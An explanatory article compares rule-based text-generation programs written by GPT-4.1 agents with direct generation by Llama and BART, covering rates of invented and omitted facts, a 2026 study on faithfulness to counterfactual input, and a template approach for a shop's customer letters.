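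Six experts read 100 texts from each of three systems. They found no invented facts in the texts from the program that GPT-4.1's agents had written. Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote directly from a prompt, made minor inventions in 7% of its texts and major ones in 5%. BART, a smaller model fine-tuned on the task, made minor inventions in 22% and major ones in 40%. The program and Llama each left out facts in 6% of texts, and 19% of the program's texts were awkward, compared with 22% of Llama's. A sample of 100 can't rule out rare errors, because a program that invents facts in 3% of its texts would still produce 100 texts without any about one time in 20.

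A larger automatic test was less favourable. The table compares the same program with Llama on five datasets, in percent.

| Test data | Grammatical, program | Grammatical, Llama | Invented facts, program | Invented facts, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 73.4 | 75.2 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| True facts | 73.0 | 98.4 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Facts with names swapped | 51.7 | 81.8 | 6.9 | 20.9 |
| Fictional facts | 73.8 | 93.7 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
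| OpenDialKG | 92.3 | 98.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

The judge was Llama 3.3 itself, which may have favoured its own style. But some of the programs, which the agents had developed on WebNLG, also crashed on the next three datasets because their dates were in a different format. Llama invented fewer facts than the program on two of the five datasets, so a rule-based program isn't necessarily more faithful.

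When a program makes a mistake, people can find and fix it. Lango and Dušek highlighted words in the output and asked two software engineers which line of code had produced each one. The engineers took 9.6 seconds on average and were always right. They also repaired every omission the experts had found, almost always in under five minutes, and a corrected program won't repeat the error. The program also produced all the WebNLG texts in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while Llama needed 6,360 seconds on a graphics processor.

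### Fluency against fidelity

Recent models are much more faithful than earlier ones when they write freely, which weakens the case for templates. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on turning sets of one to nine facts into sentences. Kimi K3, the judge with the best balance of cost and agreement with human ratings, scored faithfulness from 1 to 5. In English, models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 4.97 and the smallest models 4.70. In Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers, the smallest models averaged 1.43. Faithfulness also tended to fall as the number of facts rose.

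The researchers expected models to resist facts that contradict their training, but false facts lowered the average score by only 0.05. A different judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, found an effect three to four times larger on the same texts. Llama's 20.9% on swapped names may therefore be partly the judge's error, though the same judge found far fewer inventions in the program's texts.

Serious errors can occur even when the average error rate is low. When the data gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date, despite an instruction to keep every value exactly. In another run, an explicit instruction to treat the data as authoritative made almost no difference to the scores. Even among the largest models, about 1% of texts contained a given kind of error, such as an invented fact or a reversed relation, which would mean dozens of wrong letters for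 a shop that sends thousands.

The shop's letters must be exact in only a few places. A program can insert the decision, the dates and the amount, as in the basketball reports, and the language model can write the sentences around them. The model could still add that the shop will make an exception, and checking the inserted values would not catch this. Since the shop sends only a few kinds of letter, it would be safer to have the model write several warm versions of each in advance. An employee can read them all once, and the program can then pick one and fill in the details.
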